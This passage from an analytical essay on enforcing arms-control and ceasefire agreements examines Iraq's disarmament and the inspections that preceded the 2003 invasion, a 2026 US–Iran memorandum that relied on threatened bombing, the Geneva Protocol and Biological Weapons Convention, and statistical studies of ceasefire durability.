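After Kamel's revelations, UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq had hidden its programmes, and asked to enter more military sites and Saddam's palaces. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". The United States gave him grounds for thinking so, and in effect withdrew the promise in paragraph 22. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the Secretary of State, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made removing Saddam American policy.

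Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998. It backed down in November when the United States and Britain threatened to attack, but then obstructed the inspectors again. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. At a meeting shortly before the break, Saddam worried that his own colleagues might think he was still hiding chemical weapons, and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." If members of his inner circle needed this reassurance, the CIA could hardly have been expected to assume that the weapons were gone.

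The bombing punished Iraq for obstructing inspections, and nearly four years without UNSCOM inspections followed. In that time American intelligence had little new evidence from inside the country. Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that American agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, and based this almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had been so good at concealment that the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the analysts. They would also have found no direct evidence if Iraq had been complying, so finding none could not count in its favour.

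### Resolution 1441 and the invasion

In November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in material breach, gave it "a final opportunity to comply" and warned of "serious consequences". Iraq had thirty days to submit a complete declaration. Inspectors returned under a new body, UNMOVIC. Its head, Hans Blix, later described the Iraqi effort to find evidence and provide witnesses as "almost frantic". The inspectors found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about thirty kilometres and began having them dismantled. But Iraq could not produce weapons it no longer had, and its explanations of what had happened to them still had gaps.

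The American troops gathering in Kuwait made the threat very believable, but they also limited how long inspections could last. Early in 2003 the Pentagon told the White House that it could not keep the force ready through the summer, and that any war would be better fought in the spring. The inspectors needed more time than that to work through a decade of missing records. In February an Iraqi official, Husam Amin, told Blix over dinner, "You cannot help us, because this war is going to happen." The invasion began on 20 March.

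The table sets out how much inspectors knew at each stage.

| Period | What inspectors could establish | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to July 1995 | Iraq had worked on nuclear weapons and had made a false declaration | Whether it had made biological weapons, and what it had destroyed in secret |
| August 1995 to December 1998 | Iraq had put biological agents into bombs and warheads | Whether it had destroyed all of them |
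| December 1998 to November 2002 | Almost nothing new, because UNSCOM had left | Whether Iraq had restarted its programmes |
| November 2002 to March 2003 | Some missiles exceeded the range limit | Whether any old stocks remained |

### What the Duelfer report found

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and questioned captured officials. Its 2004 report, usually named after the group's head, Charles Duelfer, found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman summarise the report as finding that Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and had kept the skilled people it would need. The threat and the sanctions may therefore have postponed Iraq's ambitions without ending them.

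The findings show that Iraq had destroyed its main undeclared stocks in 1991, had concealed its biological weapons programme and parts of its nuclear programme until Kamel defected, and could no longer document exactly how much it had destroyed. These three facts were easy to confuse before the war. Inspectors kept returning to the gap in the records, and Iraq itself may not have known the full amount. Between 2004 and 2011, American troops found nearly 5,000 chemical munitions from the 1980s, which were scattered remnants rather than the active arsenal Washington had described.

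The invasion punished Iraq even though Iraq was not guilty of the charge that mattered most, that it had live weapons programmes. But Iraq had not fully complied. Resolution 687 required it to destroy its weapons under international supervision, so its secret destruction of weapons was itself a violation, as were the false declarations and the long-range missiles. Few governments would have invaded over those violations alone, but a government that suspected a much larger breach had real violations to cite.

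It is harder to say whether the war was an honest mistake. Debs and Monteiro, whose model of preventive war appeared earlier, argue on the blog Duck of Minerva that the main American motive was to stop a suspected nuclear programme. George W. Bush later wondered why Saddam would have risked a war he was almost certain to lose if he had no weapons, which suggests that Bush believed he had them. But in April 2002 Bush had told an interviewer, "I have made up my mind that Saddam needs to go," and in March 2003 he privately held that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. Bush seems to have believed the accusation and also wanted the war for other reasons, and the Iraqi government could not have told these motives apart.

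### Why Iraq disarmed but did not prove it

Saddam could destroy weapons on his own authority, and once they were gone no inspector could find them. To prove that he had destroyed them, he would have had to admit that Iraq had lied, and he expected the admission to bring more punishment. Resolution 687 offered no amnesty for a late confession. The threat therefore gave Iraq reason both to stop breaking the rules and to hide its past violations.

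It is uncertain how much the threat of war contributed to the disarmament. Coalition bombing had wrecked much of the nuclear programme, sanctions were crippling the economy, and the inspectors were destroying what they found. Pauly's best evidence that the threat worked is that Saddam reversed his order to restart the centrifuges, but sanctions also gave him a reason to do that.

There are reasons to doubt one popular explanation of why Iraq then failed to clear its name, which is that Saddam wanted Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988, to believe he still had his weapons. Iraq spent years publicly insisting that it had no such weapons, which would have undermined the bluff, and Pauly found no new evidence of a bluff in the Iraqi records. After his capture, Saddam did tell an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United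 States would react to his keeping inspectors out. But that remark also fits a simpler worry, that inspections would show Iran how weak the rest of his army had become.

Pauly puts more weight on Iraq's belief that nothing it did would end the sanctions. The recordings support him well for 1996 to 1998, when Saddam and his advisers said so repeatedly and American officials more or less confirmed it. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later agreed that lifting sanctions was politically impossible for American leaders. The argument is weaker at explaining why Iraq decided in the spring of 1991 to hide its past weapons programs, before it had seen how the Council would respond to honesty. Pauly also concedes that it does not explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, when it had less reason than ever to trust American promises. Iraq may have feared an invasion enough to take even a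 poor chance of avoiding it.

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) also describes disorder inside the Iraqi state. Iraq's leaders faced a dilemma because both new revelations and continued denial made the Council less likely to lift sanctions. They also struggled to get subordinates to carry out their decisions. An official who had spent years hiding documents on Saddam's orders could not be sure that a new order to hand them over was sincere, or that Saddam would not be furious at what they revealed. Officials went on behaving as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's outline of a seminar Braut-Hegghammer gave on this research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*. This helps to explain why Iraq looked guilty in years when it had largely stopped hiding weapons. It also means that a threat aimed at a ruler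 may not influence the clerks and guards whose behaviour the inspectors see.

### When inspection is itself a danger

Coe and Vaynman offer a more general explanation, which would apply even to a well-run state with nothing to hide. In their model, a state that opens itself to inspection by a rival is more likely to be caught if it arms, but may also reveal things that would help the rival in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would do better to attack using what it has learned.

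Suppose inspectors need a 60% chance of catching a secret programme to deter it, but the access they need to get above 40% would also show the rival how to kill the ruler. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides, even though both would prefer an agreement to a war. If inspectors could reach 60% without learning anything of military value, the two sides in the model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

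Iraq in the late 1990s fits this description closely. The Special Security Organization, which hid the weapons programmes, also protected Saddam. To find out whether it was still hiding anything, inspectors had to question its officers and search its buildings. They also wanted to search the palaces where Saddam lived, which were big enough to hide weapons work. Meanwhile the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters, and nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like the palaces and the organization's buildings. The targets of the December 1998 bombing included the forces that guarded the regime. American officials mostly took Iraq's resistance as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts suggested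 that Saddam might be protecting himself.

The argument works less well for other years. Between 1991 and 1995 Iraq was hiding secrets about its weapons, many of them at laboratories and factories. After Kamel defected, it gave up a large share of these secrets, with no obvious increase in the danger to Saddam. The model also leaves out false alarms, because it assumes that a state that is not arming never appears to be arming. Iraq's trouble after 1995 was largely that it appeared to be arming when it was not.

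Coe and Vaynman believe that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and there would have been no war. Against Debs and Monteiro's argument that inspectors could never prove the absence of weapons, they point out that the Iraq Survey Group settled whether Iraq had them at modest cost. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country and could question officials who no longer had to fear Saddam. UN inspectors would have found it much harder to get the same answers while he was in power. Even if they had succeeded, avoiding war would have required the United States to accept the result, and its statements in 1997 and 2002 suggest that it might have found other reasons to keep up the pressure.

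Coe and Vaynman suggest one solution, a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to do roughly this, but once the CIA had used its visits for spying, Iraq had reason to see every inspector as a spy. For a missile treaty in the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators agreed instead on a sensor outside a factory that could show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A similar sensor might have helped to monitor Iraq's factories, but it could not have shown what happened to 200 bombs in 1991.

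## Iran, 2026: a threat of renewed bombing in place of enforcement terms

On 17 June 2026 the presidents of the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war that the United States and Israel had started in February. It set no penalty for a violation. Donald Trump thought none was necessary because the United States would bomb Iran if it broke the agreement. Three weeks later American forces were bombing Iran again, in response to attacks on oil tankers. Those attacks were easy to detect, but the memorandum also dealt with uranium that no inspector had seen for a year, and the new strikes did not bring the inspectors back.

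Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for a power station, or to about 90% for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025, just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in a 12-day war. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's yardstick (Dawn, *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*). Inspectors should normally check such material every month (WDEF, *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*).

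### The penalty in the 2015 deal

An earlier agreement with Iran had contained a written penalty. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit uranium enrichment to 3.67% and accept extensive inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Any of these six countries could complain to the UN Security Council that Iran was not meeting its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council voted within thirty days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning if another permanent member insisted. Diplomats called this "snapback". Iran had agreed to it in advance and knew exactly which sanctions it would face.

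The deal's assurance proved much weaker than its penalty. The United States left in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran later exceeded those limits by a wide margin. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, two months after the 12-day war. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) dates the return of the UN resolutions to October, but the EU (2026) places it in September, which fits the thirty-day timetable. The six restored resolutions required Iran to suspend all enrichment, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

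The three European governments thus carried out their threat without a war, but they had no similar penalty left to threaten afterwards, and the IAEA could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board in November that inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the June attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). They did so under an agreement reached in Cairo in September, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*, but they did not get into the bombed sites. All field inspections then stopped in February 2026, which the IAEA's (2026) June statement attributes to the new war. Bombing seems to have damaged inspection more than snapback did, though their effects are hard to separate completely because the first bombing came before snapback.

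### What the two presidents signed

The war began on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By June it had killed more than 7,000 people, mostly in Iran and Lebanon, according to Reuters' *Donald Trump says he could still resume attacks on Iran* (2026). A ceasefire in April had stopped most of the fighting, but Iran was still obstructing the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, and the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. Pakistan mediated the agreement that was meant to reopen the strait and the ports.

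American officials read the text to reporters by telephone on 17 June (CBS News, *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S*, 2026). The table follows the version in Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026).

| Subject | American promises | Iranian promises | Left for a final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostilities | End the war, start no new one, and refrain from the threat or use of force | The same | Confirmation that the war was over, and withdrawal of American forces from Iran's vicinity |
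| Strait of Hormuz | Lift the blockade within 30 days, in proportion to the return of shipping | "Best efforts" for safe passage, free of charge for 60 days, and removal of mines | Nothing, but Iran would discuss the strait's future administration with Oman |
| Oil and money | Waive sanctions on Iranian oil at once and release frozen funds | No separate promise | A timetable for ending all sanctions, and the details of a $300 billion reconstruction plan |
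| Nuclear programme | Impose no new sanctions and send no extra forces in the meantime | Build no nuclear weapons, and keep the programme as it was | What to do with the enriched uranium, and how much Iran could enrich in future |

The two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate the final deal. Under paragraph 13, the talks would start only once both sides had begun to carry out the terms on fighting, shipping, oil and frozen funds, and would continue only as long as they kept doing so. Most of these terms were easy to observe. A shipping firm can count tankers, and a central bank knows whether it can spend its money. The nuclear questions, which outsiders could hardly observe, were left for the talks.

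The memorandum's two provisions on inspection gave inspectors no access to any site during the negotiations. The first required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on its own territory under IAEA supervision, but the two governments had yet to agree on the mechanism. The second provided for an "executive mechanism" to monitor compliance with the memorandum as a whole, but the text did not specify who would run it or what they could inspect. Iran also promised to keep its nuclear programme at the "current status quo", but nobody outside Iran knew what that was. Nine days before the signing, Grossi had told his board that the agency had lost track of the uranium at the bombed sites. Iran could have argued that keeping inspectors away from those sites was part of the status quo.

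### Trump's answer on enforcement

On 16 June, at the G7 summit in France, reporters asked Trump why the agreement had no formal enforcement provisions. "Doesn't have to," he replied, and asked whether he was supposed to take Iran to court. Instead, he said, "we're going to bomb the hell out of them if they violate the agreement" (JNS, *Trump warns Iran faces renewed strikes if nuclear deal violated*). He repeated the threat at a press conference the next day.

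Accounts of the signing date differ, but Wednesday 17 June is the best supported. Reuters reported that both presidents signed digitally that day, Trump just before a dinner at Versailles, and that Iran's Foreign Ministry considered the agreement in force the same day. Treene, Liptak and Salem, in *US releases official agreement with Iran*, expected a formal signing on Friday 19 June, and Press TV's *Third betrayal of diplomacy* (2026) reports that the ministry later referred to the "June 18" understanding. Iran's president knew about the threat when he signed, but negotiators had already settled most of the text over the weekend, so Iran had little opportunity to bargain over its wording.

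The agreement the presidents were signing also prohibited the kind of threat Trump was relying on. In paragraph 1, both countries undertook to refrain from "the threat or use of force against each other". Trump never withdrew his threat, and on 23 June he said he could restore the blockade, though he thought it highly unlikely.

Iran had good reason to believe the threat, since the United States had bombed it twice in the previous twelve months, but much less reason to believe that complying would keep it safe. Trump had also warned that he would resume bombing "if I don't like it, if they don't behave", and Iran could comply with every paragraph and still do something he didn't like. The memorandum was written to cover each side's "allies in the current war", but Israel's prime minister did not sign it.

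American officials also had a milder response in mind. One described the agreement to Treene and colleagues as a "dial" that let the United States increase economic relief as Iran's behaviour improved. Reducing that relief would hurt Iran without risking American lives, so it was a more believable response to small breaches than a bombing campaign. But the text did not allow this for oil, because the United States had promised to waive its oil sanctions immediately and keep them waived until it ended sanctions altogether.

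### Had Iran agreed to inspections?

The two governments were soon arguing in public about whether Iran had promised to admit inspectors. On 19 June a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, dismissed reports that Iran would invite the IAEA to inspect its nuclear sites, according to Press TV's *Iran rules out IAEA inspections of war-damaged nuclear sites* (2026). Four days later Trump wrote that Iran had "fully and completely agreed to highest level Nuclear inspections long into the future (Infinity!!!)" and that without that agreement there would be no further negotiations. Sim (2026), in *Trump touts Iran inspection deal as Tehran disputes terms*, also reports that an Iranian ambassador, Ali Bahreini, said a working group would discuss the question but had not yet met.

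On 24 June, Grossi indicated that his inspectors would visit Iran's enrichment sites, but Tehran insisted that this could happen only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). Grossi read the memorandum as requiring access (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*).

The published text favours Tehran on the timing, because it ties IAEA supervision to the dilution of the uranium, which depended on a mechanism that did not yet exist. Trump may have received a private assurance, but neither government published one. Grossi had a better argument that did not depend on the memorandum. He told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran's safeguards agreement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation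 Treaty (NPT) requires it to let the IAEA check its nuclear material.

Iran could therefore have been keeping to the memorandum while breaking an older agreement. Trump had threatened to bomb Iran for violating the memorandum, which he thought included inspections. If he had acted on that belief, he would have bombed Iran for breaking a promise it denied making. With a written enforcement clause, the negotiators would at least have had to settle whether the memorandum included inspections before the signing.

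### Tankers, sanctions and strikes

At first, ships returned to the strait. An average of 34 commodity carriers a day passed through after the agreement, with a peak of 59 on 24 June, according to Kpler tracking figures cited by Business Standard. Iran wanted them to take a route near its own coast, while the United States backed another along the coast of Oman. Before the end of June the two countries were exchanging attacks again. They then agreed to stop, an American official said in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes a pattern in these flare-ups in which Iran hit commercial ships, the United States made limited strikes in return, and Iran attacked American allies in the Gulf.

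The pattern broke in the second week of July, after three more tankers came under attack. Business Standard dates these attacks to "Wednesday", which would be 8 July. But if they provoked the American strikes, they must have happened by 7 July, the date of the first strikes according to Trump's letter to Congress, quoted in Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). It may already have been Wednesday in the Gulf when the American strikes hit.

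The United States hit more than 80 targets in the first wave, including air defences, coastal radars, anti-ship missiles and dozens of boats. It withdrew the oil waiver the same day. Tankers that had already sailed could complete their deliveries, but the payments would go into blocked accounts. The memorandum had promised waivers until sanctions ended, but this one had been due to expire on 21 August.

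On 8 July American forces struck about 90 more targets over a wider area, and Trump declared at a NATO summit in Ankara that the ceasefire was over. Iran fired missiles at American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait, and then attacked Jordan. Its Revolutionary Guards, the force that does most of Iran's fighting in the strait, claimed to have destroyed 85 American military installations, which seems very unlikely. Only 14 commodity carriers crossed the strait on 8 July.

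Trump did not want to give up on talks altogether. Holland and Alashray (2026) noted in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* that the fighting had pushed up oil prices, which was awkward for him before the November elections. But on 12 July the Revolutionary Guards announced that the strait would stay closed until the United States stopped interfering in the region. Trump announced the next day that he was restoring the blockade, so some chronologies date it from 13 July, although the US military set its start for the afternoon of 14 July.

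### Who broke it first?

The United States traces the dispute to the attacks on the tankers, which American officials called a "direct violation" because Iran had promised to arrange safe passage. Iran rejected the accusation and argued that the United States had broken paragraph 1 by launching military strikes. Baghaei added that the United States had been violating its obligations continuously, and that Iran would now follow "commitment for commitment".

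Each side has a fair case against the other. "Best efforts" is a weak promise, and Iran might argue that directing ships to its preferred route was a way of making safe arrangements. But shooting at the ships that declined can hardly count as an effort to protect them. If Iranian forces attacked the three tankers, as the US military and ABC News report, then Iran broke paragraph 5 before the strikes of 7 July. Those reports are easier to believe because the Revolutionary Guards now openly warn that ships sailing without their permission are at risk.

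The United States then broke paragraph 1, which ruled out any military operation against Iran and made no exception for punishing a breach. It probably also broke paragraph 10 by withdrawing the waiver, unless Iran's breach had released it from that promise. The exchanges in June make it harder to identify the first violation, and the memorandum gave nobody the job of deciding. Unlike the Europeans, who could punish Iran under the terms of the 2015 deal, the United States could punish Iran in 2026 only by breaking the memorandum.

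The threat's failure here is surprising, because attacks on tankers are highly visible violations and Trump had shown that he would bomb Iran. Perhaps Iran valued its control of the strait, its best bargaining chip, more than whatever the United States was likely to destroy. The limited strikes in June may also have led it to expect a limited response in July. And if Iran's leaders thought that Trump or Israel would eventually attack them anyway, they had less to lose by provoking him. The published record does not show how much each of these factors mattered.

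### The missing uranium

Outsiders can at least count attacks at sea, although their totals differ. The British navy's monitoring centre reported at least 17 attacks on ships in the region in November, and Kpler counted at least 19 vessels attacked in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Iranian state media claimed that more than 30 ships had hit mines in a similar period, which was more than anyone else could confirm, even though Iran was the party accused of the attacks.

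The uranium is much harder to track than large building work, which satellites can show. In late October Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). Satellites have also shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, but they can't show whether the uranium is still there. In February 2026 the agency and Western governments believed that most of the stock had survived the first bombing, though nobody had been inside to check.

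On 13 November the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material and called access "critical", in a report quoted by Hürriyet Daily News. The agency had not found that Iran was building a bomb or had moved the uranium to a secret site, but it could not rule out either. Iran was in some danger of ending up like Iraq, suspected of hiding material that it could no longer fully account for. The agency was also increasingly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected and that Iran had told it about only shortly before the 12-day war.

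The only recent inspection had been at the Bushehr power station, from 12 to 15 September. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) describes this as the agency's only visit to Iran since June 2025. That contradicts Grossi's earlier statements that inspectors had visited undamaged sites in the autumn of 2025 and Bushehr in early June 2026. Inspectors did not go to the bombed enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow, or to Isfahan, on any of these visits.

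Iran's conditions for letting IAEA inspectors in kept changing. In June it wanted a final deal first. By late August Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, was asking for an approved protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access until Iran's conditions had been met and the war had "permanently ended". Arab News' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends* reports that he suspected the agency wanted to see the damage to judge how well American weapons had worked. Iran also told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat was lifted.

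Iran was already refusing access before the July strikes. It had kept inspectors out of the damaged sites since June 2025, and it repeated its position two days after signing the memorandum. But the strikes ended the negotiations on rules for supervising the uranium, and gave Iran a stronger reason, or at least a better excuse, to refuse. A government at war has grounds to fear that an inspector's report will help its enemy choose targets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq. A government that was hiding uranium could cite the same fear as an excuse. The EU noted in September that, according to the agency, nothing technical prevented the inspectors' return.

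The threat was meant to make up for weak inspection, but Iran was now citing it as a reason to refuse inspection altogether. At the agency's board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

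In November the US military tried another way to get information, offering a $20 million reward for details of Iran's nuclear programme. A good informant could locate the uranium, but a reward that size will also attract people who invent things, and false claims would be difficult to identify without inspectors. Diplomatic pressure could push Iran to leave the NPT, which would end its treaty obligation to admit inspectors. On 8 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, and the Iranian parliament responded by taking up a bill to leave the treaty, according to Al-Sharif, in *Trump’s ‘no war, no peace’ strategy on Iran has run its course*.

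### The position in early December

By 4 December the United States and Iran had neither a working ceasefire nor a full-scale war. The 60 days for negotiating a final deal had run out in August. A few days before that deadline, The Irish Times' *No progress in talks aimed at reviving interim Iran-US deal* (2026) reported that talks to revive the memorandum were making no progress. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported that Qatar was still passing messages in December, but that Trump had lost interest in the original terms by late August. He said repeatedly that he no longer needed a deal.

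Trump was relying mostly on the blockade, which had turned back or diverted 163 vessels. American forces still carried out occasional strikes, including one on a missile site on Qeshm Island in November, and Iran still sent drones towards Bahrain and Kuwait. The blockade was easier for Trump to sustain than a bombing campaign, and it did serious harm. Al-Sharif cites an International Monetary Fund projection that Iran's economy would shrink by 7.6% in 2026. But the blockade had not reopened the strait or produced any information about the uranium. Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said on 4 December that the strait would remain closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions, with "no exceptions".

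Israel was meanwhile considering new attacks of its own. In late November its defence minister had accused Iran of developing chemical weapons, without saying where or how advanced the work was. Iran dismissed the charge as propaganda. On 4 December Trump said renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a new government. That timing depended on Israeli politics, so Iran could not prevent such an attack by complying with any terms.

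## What the state cases share, and what larger samples add

The United States made or led the threats in Korea, Vietnam, Iraq and Iran. Each agreement banned several acts, and the same threat could deter one but fail to deter another, so the table lists the main banned acts separately.

| Agreement | Act forbidden | Could others see a breach? | Who would punish, and at what cost | Was it safe to comply? | What happened |
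|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1953 | Renewed attack | Yes, within hours | Sixteen governments, at the risk of a wider war | Mostly, because armies only had to stay put | No general war since |
| Korea, 1953 | Bringing in new weapons | Partly, because officials obstructed the inspectors | The UN Command, at little cost, because it wanted to rearm anyway | Only if the other side kept to the ban too | The UN Command dropped the ban in 1957 |
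| Vietnam, 1973 | Sending troops and arms south | Yes, to American intelligence, but proving it in public was hard | The United States, by a new and unpopular air campaign | Doubtful, because Hanoi's troops in the South needed supplies | Infiltration continued without American bombing of the trail |
| Vietnam, 1973 | A general offensive | Yes | The United States, but Congress had barred the bombing | Yes, but Hanoi would have had to give up its main war aim | Saigon fell in 1975 |
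| Iraq, 1991 | Keeping banned weapons | Rarely | The United States and its allies, by air strikes or invasion | No, because sanctions stayed and Washington wanted Saddam gone | Iraq disarmed, and the invasion came anyway |
| Iran, 2026 | Endangering ships in the strait | Yes | The United States, by strikes that raised oil prices | Doubtful, because Trump or Israel might attack anyway | Attacks on tankers, then American strikes |
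| Iran, 2026 | Changing the nuclear programme | Mostly not | The United States, by more bombing | Doubtful, for the same reason | Unknown, because inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites |

Visibility alone does not explain these results. Everyone could see Hanoi's final offensive and the attacks on tankers, and the threats failed to prevent either, while Iraq got rid of weapons that inspectors might never have found. In Korea, where the ban on renewed attack held, a breach would have been visible, American troops were already there, and an army could comply by doing nothing. But with only one lasting ceasefire and several other possible reasons for it, nobody can tell from these cases how much each feature contributed.

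The United States made the threat in every case, so some of what the cases share may come from American power or politics. A weaker state might have found it easier to promise restraint, and a dictatorship would not have had to worry about Congress. Threats that worked quietly are also easy to overlook when choosing cases.

### Two treaties without inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, but it provided no inspectors or penalties. Governments could still make and store gas, and many joined on condition that they could use it against an enemy who used it first. A country attacked with gas would know about the breach from its own casualties, and might have the means to retaliate.

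In May 1942 Prime Minister Winston Churchill warned in a broadcast that if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, Britain would use it on a huge scale against military targets in Germany. President Franklin Roosevelt threatened Japan the next month over its use of gas in China, and in June 1943 he extended the threat to all the Axis powers. Both leaders paired their threats with an explicit assurance that they would not use gas first. Roosevelt made his threats even though the protocol did not bind the United States, which had signed it but did not ratify it until 1975.

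Germany and the Western Allies never used gas against each other on a large scale. Churchill's broadcast cannot explain the first two and a half years of this restraint, but its timing may have mattered little, since each side had expected retaliation from the start. The best evidence that this expectation mattered is that the countries that did suffer gas attacks could not retaliate in kind. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from 1937. Japan used little or no gas against American troops, who could have retaliated with gas. Moral objections can hardly explain Germany's restraint, because its government was murdering people with poison gas in extermination camps.

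There were also practical reasons not to use gas. The German army relied heavily on horses, which were hard to protect, and its fast offensives of 1940 and 1941 would have run into ground that its own gas had contaminated. Many officers on both sides disliked the weapon and doubted that it would win battles. These reasons explain the early years of the war better than the later ones. By 1944 Germany was desperate and had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but Allied bombers could reach German cities much more easily than German bombers could reach Allied ones. German experts also wrongly suspected that the Allies had nerve agents. Britain's objections to gas were less principled than its public promises implied. In 1940 the British planned to use it against a German landing, and in July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using it on Germany. They advised against it, partly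 because Germany would retaliate.

A false alarm was possible even where a breach would be visible. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, which the United States kept in the region in case it needed to retaliate. Hundreds of sailors and soldiers went to hospital with burns their doctors could not explain. An American medical officer traced the gas to the ship's cargo. If he had blamed the German aircraft, the Allies might have retaliated against Germany for a gas attack it had not made.

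The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further and banned governments from developing, making or storing biological weapons. It had no inspectors either. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and no government threatened a specific punishment for violations. The Soviet Union signed, and within about two years it had set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to hide a weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on Soviet biological weapons.

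In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The evidence became much stronger in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The British and American governments complained to Mikhail Gorbachev in private but imposed no public penalty, because they wanted his cooperation on Germany and nuclear weapons. Iklé had predicted this kind of reluctance. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the truth in 1992.

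The two treaties differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what a threat adds. Victims would notice at once if the protocol was broken, but the work banned by the convention looks much like vaccine research. The United States had also given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so it could no longer threaten to retaliate with them. Some Soviet officials later said they had assumed that the American programme was continuing in secret. If they believed that, they were cheating partly because they could not verify that the United States wasn't, and a stronger threat from Washington might only have confirmed their suspicions.

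### Do stronger ceasefires last longer?

Counting many agreements reduces the influence of any one unusual case, but the results can still mislead, because governments choose their terms. Suppose that 40 pairs of former enemies are fairly friendly and have a 20% chance of fighting again within ten years, while 40 hostile pairs have a 60% chance, whatever agreement they sign. If 30 friendly pairs and 10 hostile ones sign strong agreements, and the rest sign weak ones, 30% of the strong agreements will fail, compared with 50% of the weak ones. The strong terms will look effective only because friendlier pairs were more likely to sign them.

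Comparing failure rates can also understate the benefit of strong terms. Suppose that 30 of the hostile pairs and 10 of the friendly ones sign strong agreements, and that strong terms halve the risk of war. Then 25% of the strong agreements and 30% of the weak ones will fail, which looks like a reduction of only one sixth.

In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) tried to deal with this problem by studying about fifty ceasefires in wars between states since 1946. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that fighting will restart at each point, given that peace has lasted until then. She allowed for other things that affect whether peace lasts, such as how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war had been and how strong each side was. She found that peace lasted longer under stronger agreements. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, joint commissions to settle disputes and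 explicit promises by guarantors (outside parties that promise to punish whoever breaks the agreement) all helped peace last.

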